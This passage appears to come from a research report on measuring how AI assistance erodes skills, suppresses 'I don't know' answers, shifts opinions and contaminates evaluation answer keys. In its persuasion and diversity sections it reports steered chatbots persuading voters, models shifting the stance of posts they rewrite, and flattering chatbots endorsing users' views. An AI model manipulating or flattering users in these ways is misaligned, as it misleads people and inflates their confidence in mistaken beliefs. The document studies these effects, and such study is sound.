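In Trattner's invented example, delayed accuracy is 70% after practice with AI, 70% after practice without it, and 60% after the unrelated activity, while TRC is 20 points. The ETE is zero compared with unaided practice and +10 points compared with no practice. People learned as much with the AI as they would have without it, but they lost most of its help when they stopped using it. Trattner calls this pattern "verification on loan". To establish it, researchers have to show that the two practice groups' delayed scores differ by less than a margin set beforehand.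 Failing to find a significant difference is not enough.

Trattner has not run the full protocol. The paper describes one related study, which randomly assigned 552 US adults to answer-first AI, evidence-first AI or practice with sources. After a median of eight days, 474 returned to judge 16 new health claims. The odds of a correct answer were 0.79 times as high after evidence-first practice as after answer-first practice, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 1.00. If about 70% of answers were correct, that interval ranges from 11 percentage points worse to no difference. The study therefore doesn't settle which design is better, though the estimate is worse for evidence-first AI, the design that makes people think first.

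The study also cannot provide a TRC. Accuracy was 19 to 28 points higher with the AI, but every participant had it for the first four claims and not for the last four, so tiredness could explain part of the gap. The AI's verdicts were also always correct, so participants could not practise catching its mistakes.

Trattner summarises related studies with mixed results. School students with unrestricted AI did better than a control group without it on mathematics practice problems, but worse afterwards. An AI tutor designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. Doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards, but other things may also have changed. A study of decision-making found no gain or loss of skill.

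To test for capture, the library could adapt the protocol so that one group practises with the old version of a system and another with the new one. Both versions should make their usual mistakes. If the group that used the new version later does worse than the other group when working without the system, by more than the agreed margin, a protected baseline has fallen, even if the two versions are equally accurate.

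### Wrong advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

People rarely check an answer unless they suspect it might be wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice removes that suspicion. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as which vehicle a character drives, and always let them decline to answer. They picked questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so that following its advice could not be a sensible shortcut.

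In Study 1a, participants could query the live model. The later studies used stored wrong answers. Participants could request these answers in Studies 1b to 3, while in Study 4 they appeared automatically. Some participants in Studies 2 to 4 gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Study | "Don't know", without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
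|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% → 6% | Not reported |
| 1b | 44% → 3% | Not reported |
| 2, unpaid | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

If the last column counts all six questions, unpaid participants in Study 4 got 38% of the questions wrong without AI and 92% wrong with it, so some must have given up answers they would have got right. The result for unrequested advice is especially relevant to AI search summaries, which also appear without a request.

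Participants rated their confidence only in Study 2. Without payment, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when AI was available, and with payment it rose from 37.7 to 73.5. The abstract's statement that confidence "nearly doubled" fits the paid group, but in the unpaid group confidence was about two and a half times as high with AI. Payment made people ask for advice less often and answer more accurately, but it did little to restore "I don't know" answers.

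Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough, but their data also fit the simpler explanation that people believed the AI. When a correct answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%, and paid participants with AI put theirs at 73.5%. Answering was reasonable given that belief, but the belief was mistaken, because only 17% of their answers were correct. The paper does not establish the mechanism. The mechanism matters to testers because telling people how often a system is wrong might correct misplaced trust but might not help someone who has stopped asking whether they know.

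An AI that is nearly always wrong is also very different from one that is right 91% of the time. If users stopped saying "I don't know" because of the more accurate system, most of those answers would become correct, which is an improvement. A test of a live system should therefore count users' "I don't know" answers separately for questions the system gets right and questions it gets wrong.

Testers can also track people's own judgement during use by having them answer before they see the AI's response. In an experiment described in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided on each of 300 trials whether 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. They switched on 32.7% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of those where it agreed. The paper reports that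 the interaction increased participants' own bias. Their first answers would reveal such an increase even if they rejected the AI's advice every time.

### Moving towards the system's view

Factual errors are fairly easy to count, but a system can also shift opinions on questions that have no correct answer. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports two experiments, published in March 2026, with more than 2,500 participants. They wrote short essays on subjects such as the death penalty, some with AI autocomplete suggestions that favored one side. Afterwards, those who had seen these suggestions were almost half a point closer to that side, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who had not. About three quarters of the people with AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

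The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Participants chose whether to accept them, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between the randomised groups. Still, a tester who checks only how much AI text ends up in an essay could miss the influence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible mechanism, in which writers with AI help stop drawing ideas from memory and start evaluating and elaborating on the ideas in front of them.

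The result fits an earlier one from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The study had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, and found that a slanted assistant changed both their posts and their answers to a later survey.

Slanted search summaries had a smaller effect. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about disputed health topics. Each page had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Both kinds of summary moved people's attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the summaries that stressed harms clearly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Xu and colleagues preregistered their main hypotheses but measured the effects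 of a single page.

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the slant. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested both chatbots steered to argue a side and chatbots given no such instruction. Across all conversations, voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position, but the steered chatbots accounted for the whole effect. They moved people over 10 points more than the unsteered chatbots, which had no detectable effect. The interval for the unsteered chatbots excluded even the smallest effect that Aldahoul and colleagues had registered as meaningful.

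By contrast, *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that its voice chatbots shifted people towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough, even when the chatbots were not instructed to persuade. That study covered one subject and used spoken conversation, so both results may be right. Together they show that a political slant in a system's answers is poor evidence that its users' views have shifted, so testers have to measure those views directly.

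Evidence on warnings is also mixed. The 2026 writing experiments tested a disclaimer like the one under many chatbots, and people were still influenced. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some protection from a general warning before a conversation. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) likewise found that ChatGPT persuaded people less after they had read that it was biased. However, that experiment's 2,144 participants started with views that most academic economists reject, so the warning probably kept some of them from correcting a mistaken view. Testers should measure whether a warning makes beliefs more accurate, since a warning that makes people distrust everything would also reduce persuasion.

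### Falling diversity of views and sources

If many people use the same few systems, their effects may show up across a whole population. One sign is that people read fewer sources. If pᵢ is the share of citations or visits that goes to source i, the effective number of sources is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … )

Ten sources with equal shares give a figure of 10. If one source gets 55% and the other nine get 5% each, the figure drops to about 3, although a simple count would still be ten.

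Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, looked for narrowing of this kind in Google's results. They ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 across 243 countries and collected 2.8 million results. The AI answers varied less in content than conventional results in every category of query. The difference remained after a model paraphrased a sample of both, so writing style alone does not explain it. The AI answers also linked less often to sites outside the 1,000 most visited, and to fewer sources with a high credibility rating.

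With so many results, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so the size of each difference matters more than its significance. Aral and colleagues audited search results and did not test any users, although the paper's subtitle mentions human judgement. For effects on people, they rely on other work, including a Pew analysis in which Google users clicked a conventional result on 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. Fewer clicks could mean that users checked less, or just that the summary had answered a simple question.

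Opinions can also appear to converge because software rewrites them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had language models "improve" people's posts while preserving their meaning. One model, Gemma 3, made the posts more supportive on every topic except atheism, where it made them less supportive. Models from different families shifted posts in largely similar directions. Users of a rival chatbot may therefore make a poor comparison group, because their chatbot could be influencing them in the same way.

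Agreement on its own doesn't show capture, because people also converge on what is true. If a court struck down a law and more users of a search engine come to agree that it did, the system has informed them. To distinguish capture from learning, evaluators can compare the beliefs of users and non-users on questions the system gets right and questions it gets wrong.

| | Questions the system gets right | Questions the system gets wrong |
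|---|---|---|
| Users who answer correctly | 85% | 35% |
| Non-users who answer correctly | 70% | 60% |

Users agree with the system more often on both kinds of question, which makes them better informed in the first column and worse informed in the second. A measure of agreement would combine these two effects. The second column shows only dependence on the system's mistakes, so the library would need to make the comparison before and after an update to find out whether the update made things worse.

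Users and non-users differ in other ways, such as age, so researchers should ideally assign access at random. Where that is impossible, a staggered launch can help. Aral and colleagues found that Google's AI summaries spread from 7 countries to 229 between 2024 and 2025, but not to France or Turkey. Those two countries could serve as a comparison, although people there can still use chatbots.

Capture can also leave the diversity of opinion unchanged. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a finding that flattering chatbots endorse users' views almost 50% more than other people do, and that users trust them more for it. A chatbot that confirms everybody's opinion leaves opinions as varied as before but makes people more confident in their mistaken beliefs. The own-policy score would also rise if the operator tuned the chatbot on user ratings.

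### When the baseline depends on the system

A baseline can fail even if nobody leaks the test questions. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong year for a bridge collapse. A reporter copies the year into an article, and an encyclopedia cites the article. When the library's two question writers look up the date, one finds the article and the other finds the encyclopedia. They agree, so the wrong year enters the answer key, and the library marks the chatbot's error as correct.

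Let s be the share of the key that merely repeats the system's answers, and p the system's true accuracy. If the contaminated questions are no easier or harder than the rest, measured accuracy is

s + (1 − s)p

Suppose true accuracy falls from 91% to 84%. If the library rewrites its key between the two tests and s rises from zero to 20%, the second score will be 87.2%, which hides almost half of the fall. If s rose to about 44%, the score would not fall at all. A biased judge model would have the same effect, but here a careful human marker would make the same mistake.

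Surveys can fail in a similar way. If a fifth of the respondents to an online survey paste the questions into a chatbot, their answers reflect the chatbot's output instead of their own opinions. Respondents who write their own answers may still use AI to polish them, and *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* shows that polishing can change the stance of a text. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) treats the change in how readers see the writer's opinion as a separate distortion. A researcher who measures public opinion from posts could therefore find a shift even if nobody had changed their mind.

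The first safeguard is a dated archive. For older facts, the library can use copies of reference works made before the system's launch, which the system cannot have influenced. For later events, it should save the sources on the day and note where each got its information. An archive can still be wrong, and it becomes less useful as the questions turn to newer events. Marchal and colleagues call for technical systems that record where content came from, which would make this tracing easier.

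Direct measurement avoids the chain of copies. The library can read the court's judgment instead of an article about it, get vote totals from the election authority, or send someone to count the seats in a council chamber. This is slow, so the library can limit it to the kind of mixed sample it uses to audit its answer key.

To measure opinions and skills, the library needs people to answer unaided, which they can do in a supervised room or a live interview, with no phone or second screen. For online surveys, the library can add a few trap questions, like those about films, to which a common chatbot gives a distinctive wrong answer. Someone working alone might guess or say "I don't know", but would rarely make the same mistake. The library needs to replace these questions regularly. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried newer models, all of them failed the hardest question but often got the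 others right.

Even unaided respondents may remember what a chatbot told them last week. A study of users should measure this effect, among others, but the library should not use the respondents' answers to build its answer key. It should also trace 100 randomly chosen entries in the key back to their origin. If 20 of them lead only to text that appeared after the system's launch and has no known human source, the library should assume that s could be as high as 20% and check those entries against original records before reporting that accuracy has held steady.
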